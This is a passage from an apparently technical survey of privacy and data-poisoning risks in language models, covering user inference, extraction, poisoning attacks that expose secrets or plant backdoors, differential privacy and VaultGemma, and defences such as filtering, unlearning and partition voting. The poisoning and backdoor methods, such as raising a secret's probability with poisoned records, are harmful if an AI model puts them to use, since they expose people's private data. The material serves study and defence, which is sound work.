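Membership inference requires an exact copy of the document. In user inference, the attacker tests whether any of a person's writing was in the training data, and can use other texts by the same person to do so. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has a few of somebody's emails, but not the ones that a company used for fine-tuning. The attack works because people repeat themselves. A model that has learned someone's favourite phrases, topics and signature will also predict their other emails better.

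For m texts x₁, …, xₘ by the person, the score is

(1/m) · Σ log(p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)),

where p is the probability from the fine-tuned model and p_ref is the probability from a reference model that has not seen the person's data. A high score suggests that the person's writing was in the fine-tuning data.

Kandpal and colleagues proved that, for models that match their training data perfectly, the expected score depends on how much of the data the person contributed and how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Suppose someone ends half their messages with "measure twice, swear once", and other people use the phrase in one message in 1,000. The table covers only this phrase and applies when everybody contributes the same amount of data.

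| Number of users | Person's share of the data | How common the phrase is in the training data | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.105% | 0.024 |

Among 100 users, this person makes the phrase six times as common, which is easy to notice. Among 10,000 users, the same person makes it only 5% more common.

The researchers tested the attack on models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news articles or emails from the energy company Enron. Its success varied between datasets and was sometimes nearly perfect. They also altered some users' texts slightly so that all texts by the same user shared a feature, such as a characteristic phrase. This improved the attack's AUC by up to 40%.

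User inference attacks, which try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model, can measure how much distinctive writing increases that person's privacy risk. Distinctive writing also makes people easier to identify from their public posts. The attacks are likely to be much weaker against pretraining, where each person contributes a tiny share of the data.

### Can a huge corpus hide one person?

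A large pretraining corpus probably protects most of the people in it, because a model can store only a tiny part of what it trains on and usually sees each document only a few times. The effect of a single document also fades as training continues. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted near the start of the 50-billion-token stage had kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that even a well-equipped attacker would learn little about a typical document.

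Maricato objects that averages hide the few people who are badly exposed. On a benchmark with properly matched groups, repeated sampling from the Pythia models added no significant information about whether a text was in the training data beyond what a program could tell from the text alone. But the same kind of sampling reproduced exact contact details from 83 documents, so an auditor who looked only at the first result would wrongly conclude that the models were safe.

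These two findings are compatible because one describes typical documents and the other describes documents chosen for their sensitive details. The number of people who can be exposed also depends on the size of the corpus. If one document in a million were extractable, that would be about 10,000 documents in Olmo 3's pool of 9.97 billion. Membership tests on average documents could not rule out a rate that low.

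A huge corpus gives most people some protection, but no particular person can be sure they are safe. Anna Weber's address is probably hard to extract if it appears in one comment that the model trained on only once. It becomes easier to extract if other sites copy the comment, or if a developer later fine-tunes a model on the forum. Weber controls none of this, and she may not know the comment exists.

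### Poison that exposes other people's data

An attacker who can add training data may also be able to weaken a typical person's privacy protection. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoned examples can make a model reveal more about other people's data. The poisoned examples have to make the model behave as differently as possible depending on whether the target was in the training set. Adding copies of the target would not help, because the model would then memorize it whether or not the original was included.

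The idea is easiest to see in a program that labels a picture by a majority vote of the three most similar pictures in its training set. The attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a cat is in that set, and adds three pictures:

1. An exact copy with the correct label, "cat".
2. An exact copy with the wrong label, "dog".
3. A slightly altered copy, also labelled "dog".

If the original is in the training set, it and the two exact copies are the closest matches, and the model predicts "cat" by two votes to one. If the original is missing, the altered copy becomes the third closest match and the model predicts "dog". The attacker can therefore tell from the predicted label whether the original was in the training set.

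Tramèr and colleagues found a similar, though less neat, effect in neural networks. They added eight poisoned images for each target to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. This raised the share of targets they could detect from 7% to 59%, with false alarms for only 0.1% of images outside the training set. The poison had the greatest effect on examples that had been the hardest to detect.

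Poisoning also made extraction easier. The researchers hid a random six-digit number in a collection of Wikipedia text and trained a language model on it. Without poisoning, an attacker typically needed 9,018 guesses to find the number. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the typical number of guesses to 230.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets secrets such as identity and credit card numbers. The attacker knows the form of the record that contains the number, but not the number. The poison makes similar but wrong numbers less probable, so the true one stands out when the model trains on the real record. In one test on a small GPT-2 model, 100 poisoned examples raised the probability of the correct nine-digit number from 0.003 to 0.44.

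They then targeted 100 made-up secrets at once. Attackers who could only add data succeeded 86% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and up to 100% according to its results, compared with at most 15% without poisoning. The models did about as well as before on ordinary benchmarks.

Each model trained on the data 20 times, which strongly favours memorization. The attacker also needed a substitute model with a matching design. Neither this experiment nor *Truth Serum* poisoned the pretraining of a large model on web text, where the target might appear only once and the poison would be a much smaller share of the data.

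The danger is more immediate in federated learning, where a malicious participant can send false updates instead of relying on text. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten participants, one of them malicious. In the resulting language models, between 83% and 100% of the other participants' secrets had a probability above one half, so an attacker could expect to recover each of those secrets within a few tries. Without the attack, at most 7% of the secrets had a probability that high.

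## Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Differential privacy is a property of a training method that limits how much any one unit of data can change the model. Developers can't tell in advance which few people a model will expose, and with differential privacy they don't need to. The limit holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. But it also makes the model less accurate, because it applies to useful data as well as to private details such as addresses. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, as part of their fifth premise, that this loss of accuracy is too great for large models.

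### What the guarantee limits

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one unit of data. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The probabilities come from random choices during training. Epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. Delta allows for a tiny chance of failure, and developers usually set it no higher than about one divided by the number of units.

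Suppose D contains the Brightwell comment and D′ does not, and let O be the set of models that complete "Anna Weber lives at 14" with "Mill Lane". In the earlier example, ordinary training produced such a model in 1% of runs without the comment and 90% of runs with it. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, e^ε is about 7.4, so the comment can raise the 1% to at most 7.4%. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000, and under the formula training could produce such a model in almost every run.

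The same budget protects an unpredictable secret better. A model trained without any data about a person would produce their random nine-digit identity number about once in a billion tries. Multiplying that chance by 3,000 gives only 3 in a million.

The formula also limits membership inference. At ε = 2, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most 7.4% of the training data. Without privacy measures, Banaei and colleagues' test detected 3.8% of documents that appeared once in pretraining, so the guarantee may change little for a typical web page. It would matter much more in fine-tuning, where Ilić and colleagues detected over 80% of some training sets at the same false alarm rate.

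### Limiting gradients and adding noise

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the ordinary training loop in two places:

1. The software picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each unit of data in it.
2. It shortens every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no unit can pull harder than that.
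3. It averages the gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the average.
4. It updates the parameters with the noisy average and starts again with a new batch.

The noise hides any influence a unit still has after the second step. Each update uses up some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant computes the total. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, because an attacker doesn't know which updates included a given unit.

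The noise needed to hide one unit does not depend on the batch size. A larger batch therefore reduces the noise in the average, which is why private training uses very large batches.

### Does privacy require more users than parameters?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns a single private average. N users each submit a vector with d entries and a length of at most Δ. For any (ε, δ)-differentially private method, there is some set of vectors for which the expected squared error is at least of order

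c(ε, δ) · dΔ² / (N² · (log 2d)⁴),

where c(ε, δ) is a factor that does not shrink as the budget gets tighter.

The main part of this expression, dΔ²/N², is also roughly the error of the simplest private method. One user can shift the average by about Δ/N in any direction, so the method adds noise of about that size to each of the d entries. The squared errors add up to d · (Δ/N)².

The survey assumes that Δ grows like √d, which turns the bound into d²/N². It concludes that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible with a trillion parameters. But as with the survey's theorem on poisoning, the absolute error is large because the vectors are long. Relative to Δ², the error is d/N², so N only has to be much larger than √d, which is one million for a trillion parameters.

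A defender of the survey could reply that comparing the noise with Δ makes it look too small, because noise that is small compared with one user's gradient could still be larger than the much shorter average gradient. The table uses the earlier estimate that the gradient from a 50-token comment is about 141 times as long as the true gradient. It assumes a trillion parameters and one such comment per user, and leaves out the logarithm and the budget factor.

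| Users | Squared error as a share of Δ² | Error as a share of Δ | Error compared with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 100% | 141 times as long |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.14 times as long |

One usable average would take more than a hundred million users, though a billion would be enough. Training needs many thousands of averages from the same privacy budget, so each needs more noise, although some of that noise cancels out over time. The theorem also assumes the worst possible set of vectors, and real gradients may be easier to average. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many users a private language model needs.

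### How much smaller private models have to be

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how differential privacy affects the accuracy of language models. They trained models that fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They found that they could predict a model's loss from its size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. Accounting software can calculate this ratio for any combination of privacy budget, batch size and number of people. The researchers could therefore estimate the best way to use a given amount of computing without training a new model each time.

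The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best models usually used between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 without privacy.

More computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model with 114 million parameters. Reducing it further would have required more people or a looser privacy budget. Loosening the budget alone does not help much either. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more as it does at ε = 1 than as it does in ordinary training.

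McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a private model with a billion parameters well might take data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. That number of people is much closer to the survey's reading of Theorem 1, in which N must exceed d, than to the weaker condition that N must exceed √d, which is only about 32,000 here. Without privacy, a model of this size trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 40 million sequences of the length that McKenna and colleagues used, so privacy multiplies the data needed by about 25.

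### VaultGemma

Google used these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the model with differential privacy from the start, on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

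Training took 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That is 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters without differential privacy.

The published settings also show how private training can work even though the average gradient is small. The noise in each update was about 4% as long as the longest gradient that a single sequence could contribute. By Aach and colleagues' measurements of gradient noise, the true gradient would be about 3% to 5% as long as a typical sequence's gradient, so the noise and the useful signal were about the same size. The signal could still build up over many updates because it changed slowly, while the noise pointed in a new random direction each time. If the same noise had been added to a batch of 1,000 sequences,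 it would have been hundreds of times as long as the signal.

VaultGemma's scores are similar to those of models from about five years earlier. The table compares it with GPT-2, from 2019, and with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
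| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy accounts for only part of the gap. The relative loss is largest on TriviaQA, which depends most on memorized facts.

The developers looked for memorization by running the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no exact copies and no near copies that differed by 10% or less, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorized some passages. However, a million passages are a small sample of nearly 13 billion sequences. If 3 in every million sequences were extractable, or about 38,000 in total, a random sample of that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The formal guarantee covers the passages that the test missed, at least when a secret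 appears in only one sequence.

VaultGemma appears to be the largest publicly described language model with private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is VaultGemma. A November 2026 audit, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Nobody has shown that private pretraining works at the size of today's leading models.

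### Facts that only one person wrote down

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from a single example, and Feldman showed that such learning can be necessary for accuracy. Suppose a home-repair assistant that has never seen a certain boiler fault would guess the right answer 1% of the time. If one post explains the fault, a model trained on it with ε = 2 can be right in at most 7.4% of training runs. In the earlier example, about 9.5% of future questions concerned faults with a single post, and a private model with these odds would get nearly all of them wrong.

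This limit does not depend on the number of parameters or users. Adding a billion users helps only if some of them write about the same fault. For rare facts, this limit is a stronger argument against accurate private models than Theorem 1, because no better training method can overcome it.

According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), training with differential privacy means that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Ideally, a model trained this way would lose only rare private facts.

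Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that the loss is broader. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some about AI products and science topics that had no article when GPT-J was trained. The model wrote its own articles on those topics, and software split them into separate claims and checked each against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the average share of correct claims.

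| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and differential privacy at ε = 8 removed the whole gain. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on those topics. But people who checked a sample of the articles found more unsupported claims in the private model's text. Among the more accurate articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

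VaultGemma did poorly in the same kind of test. On the science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma therefore scored about the same as GPT-2, which could not have trained on Wikipedia's articles on these topics because they were written after its release.

Ramesh and colleagues found that noise during training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. When a private model has failed to learn a fact, it still has to complete the sentence, so it often generates something false instead of leaving the fact out.

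One experiment tested how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it by training the small GPT-2 model on made-up facts, such as the capital of an invented country. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at ε = 30, it learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none. These counts come from a small dataset with five facts at each frequency. They probably overstate the difficulty for a model like VaultGemma, which trained with huge batches that dilute the noise and answered 11% of trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. Still, a private model is likely to learn facts about a water filter that a thousand websites repeat, but miss a fact about an obscure filter that only one plumber knows.

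### When a secret appears in five sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, and a secret may appear in several. Suppose k sequences contain Weber's address. Removing them one at a time applies the basic formula k times, which gives a combined guarantee with

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

Researchers call this group privacy. For five sequences under VaultGemma's budget, ε rises from 2 to 10 and δ from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Although δ remains tiny, the multiplier e^ε grows from 7.4 to about 22,000. The table shows the highest probability the guarantee allows of a model guessing a secret that it would otherwise guess once in a million tries.

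| Sequences with the secret | Epsilon | Multiplier | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | No useful limit |

A secret that is easier to guess loses its protection after fewer sequences. If a model would guess Weber's street 1% of the time, three sequences are enough to make the limit useless.

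The privacy guarantee for a secret can weaken even if nobody repeats it, because the training data may contain several copies of the same document. VaultGemma's training mix included some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Other websites may also have copied the comment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of someone who mentions a secret in five emails. With ε = 3 for each email, the multiplier for all five exceeds 3 million. They note that more careful accounting gives better limits, but these also weaken quickly as repetitions increase.

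The table shows only what the guarantee rules out. A model might not reveal a secret even if it appeared seven times in the training data, and the memorization test found no copied passages even though some training documents were repeated. But when data is repeated, the evidence of safety comes from testing, and the formal guarantee adds little.

### Protecting everything one user wrote

A developer can make the user the unit of privacy, so that the guarantee covers everything one person contributed. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice where data clearly belong to particular users. They used sequences as the unit for VaultGemma because its data, mostly web pages and other documents, are not matched to users. A crawled page rarely identifies everyone who wrote it, so nobody could offer a reliable user-level guarantee for an ordinary web corpus.

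The problem is easier in fine-tuning, where a company may have its own customers' accounts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two training methods. The first draws individual examples at random, as in ordinary private training, but accounts for the possibility that one user may have written several of them. The second draws whole users, combines each user's gradients into one and limits its length.

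Charles and colleagues worked out an exact privacy calculation for the first method, which made it the better choice in some settings. Drawing whole users did better when each user's examples were diverse, probably because ten different posts by one person carry more information than ten similar ones, and combining them before limiting the gradient preserves some of it. They made the methods practical for data from several hundred thousand people and for models a few hundred million parameters in size. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines the simpler alternative of limiting the number of examples per user and applying group privacy.

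User-level differential privacy needs many users. One person's data can affect a model more than a single sequence does, so hiding it takes more noise. Kandpal and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall sharply with small groups of users, and note that studies typically use datasets with around 100,000 users or more. A hospital with 2,000 patients may therefore have too little data to use the protection its patients most need.

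*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that Google trained with differential privacy to suggest and correct words on its Android keyboard. One English model learned from about 12 million devices, with a guarantee that covers each device's entire contribution. By a standard conversion, its privacy budget corresponds to ε of about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 8.3 for the model it was tested against. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about equally fast with both models.

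This shows that strong user-level privacy is possible in practice with little loss of accuracy, but these models have at most 10 million parameters. They also perform a narrow task in which common phrases matter most, so a keyboard can be useful even if its model has learned no obscure facts.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that companies can use the term "differential privacy" loosely. They cite a system in Apple's iOS 10 with ε = 14, which allows a change in the protected data to multiply the probability of an output by about 1.2 million. If a company collects data under a fresh privacy budget every day, the total privacy loss keeps growing. A claim of differential privacy means little without ε, δ, the unit of data protected and the period the budget covers.

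### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Most private language models start from a base model trained without differential privacy. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) showed that this can work well at ε = 3 or 8 if developers choose the training settings carefully. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. The model was right 87.8% of the time at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

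The same researchers also privately fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes to generate text. Scores rose with model size from 38.5 to 43.8, compared with 48.1 without privacy. A simple reading of Theorem 1 would suggest the opposite, since larger models have more entries to add noise to. Perhaps a well-trained base model needs to change in only a few directions, so most of the noise does little harm.

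These results probably differ from Ramesh and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is a general skill that a model can learn from thousands of examples without depending on any one of them. A fact about a new AI product may appear in just a few articles, so learning it depends much more on each one.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the title of the 2021 paper overstates the guarantee, which covers only the fine-tuning data. If pretraining stored Weber's address, private fine-tuning on customers' emails would not remove it. The VaultGemma report calls the result a false sense of security and describes the risk as greatest for openly released models, whose parameters anyone can examine.

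Differential privacy can also make fine-tuning on sensitive records much less effective. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays that contained personal information and on medical cases to which they had added patient identifiers. Differential privacy removed most of the gain from fine-tuning. Stopping training early prevented much of the memorization, but it helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details, which are often the sensitive ones.

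Their alternative uses two models, each trained on half of the records. If one model gives a word a much higher probability than the other does, it has probably learned something specific to its half, and a penalty discourages it from raising that probability further. On both kinds of record, this brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. But it gives no guarantee against untested attacks, and a secret that appears in both halves would not trigger the penalty.

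### Why federated learning is not enough

Federated learning keeps people's data on their devices, but it aims to produce the same model as central training. If that model would memorize an address, the federated one may too. Many researchers have described federated learning as private because the data stay on the devices, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call an extremely damaging misconception. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make the same point about sharing parameters instead of data.

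The gradients can also reveal a person's text before training ends. Many language models have a separate list of numbers for each token in their vocabulary, and in the simplest design a gradient changes only the lists for tokens the person typed. Anyone who receives that gradient can then identify the words, though not their order.

Secure aggregation protocols hide individual gradients and give the server only their sum, but they don't stop the finished model from memorizing training data. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues note in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that basic federated systems don't necessarily include differential privacy and offer little protection against a malicious operator.

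In Google's newer keyboard system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of keeping it on the device. Only programs on a published list can decrypt the data, and only inside protected hardware on Google's servers. The programs add the noise required for differential privacy before they release a model. Outsiders can inspect the programs to verify this, which was impossible with the older system. The finished model's privacy comes from the noise, but the hardware has to protect the data until the noise is added. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security weaknesses.

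### Secrets in other people's data

Even a perfect user-level guarantee protects people only for what they wrote themselves, and Weber did not write the comment about her. If only one person ever posted her address, the guarantee still helps her, because it limits that person's whole contribution, including the address. If five neighbours posted it, a guarantee of ε = 2 for each of them weakens to ε = 10 for Weber, just as it does for five sequences.

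Emails and chats raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, explains that a developer can treat an email as belonging to the sender alone or to several people. Treating it as belonging to several people protects recipients too, but makes training harder because each person is connected to more of the data. It also requires a record of everyone connected with each message. A company can list an email's senders and recipients, but no such list exists for everyone the email mentions.

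El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that some information is inherently shared between people. Police identified the suspect in the Golden State Killer case through DNA evidence although they had no record of his own DNA, and a patient's hereditary illness reveals something about their relatives. The survey mentions versions of differential privacy that account for these links. These versions would have to hide the combined influence of everyone who knows the secret, which takes more noise.

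Differential privacy does not prevent attribute inference either. A differentially private model can still guess where a commenter lives from the last frost date they mention, because it would make the same guess without having trained on that commenter's data.

Hannah Brown and colleagues argued in 2022, in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, that differential privacy's guarantee does not match what people mean by privacy. Whether information is private depends on who shares it, with whom and for what purpose, but a training program has only the text. They concluded that developers should train language models on text that people wrote explicitly for public use. This would exclude the neighbours' emails about Weber. The forum comment is harder to classify, because its author intended it to be public but Weber did not.

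## Filtering, provenance and other defences against poisoning

Li and colleagues group defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, software removes suspicious examples. During training, the developer selects reliable examples or limits the effect of the others. After training, the developer inspects or repairs the model, which usually requires access to its parameters and a small dataset known to be clean.

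Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers with a few labels and far fewer parameters than a large language model, so it may not show how well the same defences would protect one.

### Quality filters and deduplication

Quality filters remove badly written pages, and deduplication removes repeated text. These defences stop poison only if it looks odd or contains long repeated passages, which was true of Bouaziz and colleagues' jumbled text but not of Graf and colleagues' short comments. An attacker can also use a language model to word every comment differently.

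At Graf and colleagues' rates, the filters still force an attacker to post about 25 comments for each one that survives. But the developer also loses honest text. The Olmo 3 project discarded 96% of its crawled pages, and a classifier that scores text by its resemblance to examples of good writing may remove a larger share of text written in a rare dialect.

### Removing outliers

Other defences compare contributions with one another and discard the unusual ones. A popular rule in federated learning, MultiKrum, assumes that at most f of n participants are attackers. In its most robust form, it has three steps:

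1. For each participant's vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself, and average their squared distances from it.
2. Discard the f vectors with the largest averages.
3. Return the mean of the rest.

Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that MultiKrum is robust. With five attackers among 1,000 participants, their formulas put the worst-case squared error between 2% and 122% of the variance among honest participants' vectors. The error of plain averaging has no upper limit, because one participant can send an arbitrarily long vector.

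Their proof also includes a case in which 990 honest participants submit 0, five honest ones submit −1 and five attackers submit 0.99. MultiKrum keeps all five attackers and discards the five honest participants who submitted −1, because 0.99 is slightly closer to the majority's value.

### Recorded and verified sources

A developer can also check where data came from. Some image datasets now publish cryptographic hashes, which let a developer reject a picture that an attacker has swapped in after buying the expired domain that hosted the original. But this check also rejects pictures that their owners have only resized.

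A digital signature also shows who vouches for a file. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partner agencies advised organisations to track the origin of their training data, verify it with hashes and sign trusted versions.

These methods show that data has not changed, but not that it is true. A hash of the Brightwell comment would prove only that the corpus contains exactly what the commenter wrote. Records of origin are more useful once someone has discovered a lie, because the developer can then find everything else from the same source. For a web crawl, though, the record is often just an address and a date. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, recommend tracking provenance early in a model's development but list it among directions for future research.

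### Identity checks for contributors

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend work on proof of personhood, which would give each person one unique digital identifier. Some existing schemes approximate this through a web of trust, in which people vouch for one another. On the home-repair forum, the attacker would have one account instead of five, which would reduce their share of the accounts that write in the dialect from 25% to 6%. A developer could also limit how much each person contributes and offer user-level differential privacy.

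Contributors would lose their anonymity, because a single identifier would connect everything a person writes on every site. Lermen and colleagues had to infer such connections from people's posts, but anyone who obtained the register could look them up. People who write about an illness or a violent partner might stop posting.

An issuer could reduce this risk by giving each person a different identifier on each site. But then a developer could not tell when one person had posted on thousands of sites, which is how Graf and colleagues imagine a poisoner would work. An attacker can also pay real people to post, so proof that a commenter is human does not show that the comment is honest.

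### Smaller, trusted collections

Leaving the open web out of the training data would remove most of these opportunities for poisoning. It would also cut Olmo 3's final mix from 5.93 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion, and the loss would be greatest for subjects that only forum users write about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect that restricting developers to high-quality datasets would greatly harm performance.

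A smaller collection is safer only if outsiders cannot change it. Wikipedia is much better checked than a forum, but a well-timed edit can still end up in a snapshot. Code and academic papers also come from many authors the developer doesn't know.

### Clean post-training and searches for backdoors

Post-training on clean data does not reliably undo poisoning picked up from the open web. It greatly weakened the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents still ran the attacker's command afterwards. Training aimed at a particular backdoor works better, but the developer has to know about the backdoor first.

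Some developers search the finished model for a trigger. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that many defences use clean data to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, software can look for the smallest change that makes the model give every clean picture a particular label, then repeat the search for each label. If "dog" needs only a tiny patch in one corner while every other label needs large changes, the patch is probably close to a trigger.

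Searching for a backdoor's trigger is practical when a model has only ten labels. A language model has no short list of possible outputs, and the trigger can be any phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. Gradients can guide the search, but the developer still has to guess what the backdoor does. The proof that some backdoors are undetectable assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it does not show that a forum commenter could plant one.

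### Unlearning known poison

If a developer discovers the Brightwell comments after training, retraining without them would remove their influence but could take as much computation as the original training. Unlearning adjusts the finished model to try to get nearly the same result with less computation.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that classified film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received the exact set of poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method removed every kind of poison, and methods that worked on images often failed on text.

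Continuing to train on clean data worked well against poison meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, accuracy had fallen to 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. This usually failed against targeted poison, even when the model's overall accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent, which reverses training steps on the poisoned examples, reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

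The researchers also tested for hidden traces. They added faint random noise ξ to some training pictures and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to each original picture and calculated

⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. These values average about zero if the model has never encountered the noise. None of the methods removed every trace, although a standard membership test suggested that most had worked. Passing a membership test is therefore weak evidence that poison is gone.

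Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they tested on linear and logistic regression. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples would, and it moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and clean data changes only the first. If poison has moved the second from 0 to 5, training on clean data will not move it back. A trigger that honest people never write may have a similar effect in a language model.

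*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses the case where a developer has found only some of the poison. It improves a method that weakens the parameters most important to the known poison, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Retraining would not solve the problem, because the undiscovered poison would plant the trigger again. If an attacker got 1,500 documents into a corpus and the developer found 80% of them, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

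However, *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. Attackers can also target unlearning itself. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack on methods designed to remove data approximately and retrain the model whenever their estimated error gets too large. The attacker contributes data that causes a large error when deleted, so the developer has to retrain more often.

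### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that comes with a guarantee for each answer:

1. A hash function assigns every training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example does not move any other.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. When someone asks a question, all k models answer it, and the most common answer wins.

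An inserted document goes into one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted documents is at most

(a − b)/2, rounded down.

A tie-breaking rule sometimes lowers this number by one.

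Suppose there are 1,001 parts and the vote is 600 to 401. Up to 99 inserted documents cannot change the answer, because even if each changed a vote, the result would be 501 to 500. A hundredth could reverse it. The guarantee holds whatever the documents contain, provided that each model's training always gives the same result for the same data. Editing an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another.

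Protecting against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of at least 501 votes, such as 751 to 250. Three-quarters of the models would have to agree, compared with 60% in the first example. Even a unanimous vote protects against only 500 documents. At Graf and colleagues' rates, an attacker could get 501 comments into the corpus by posting about 12,700.

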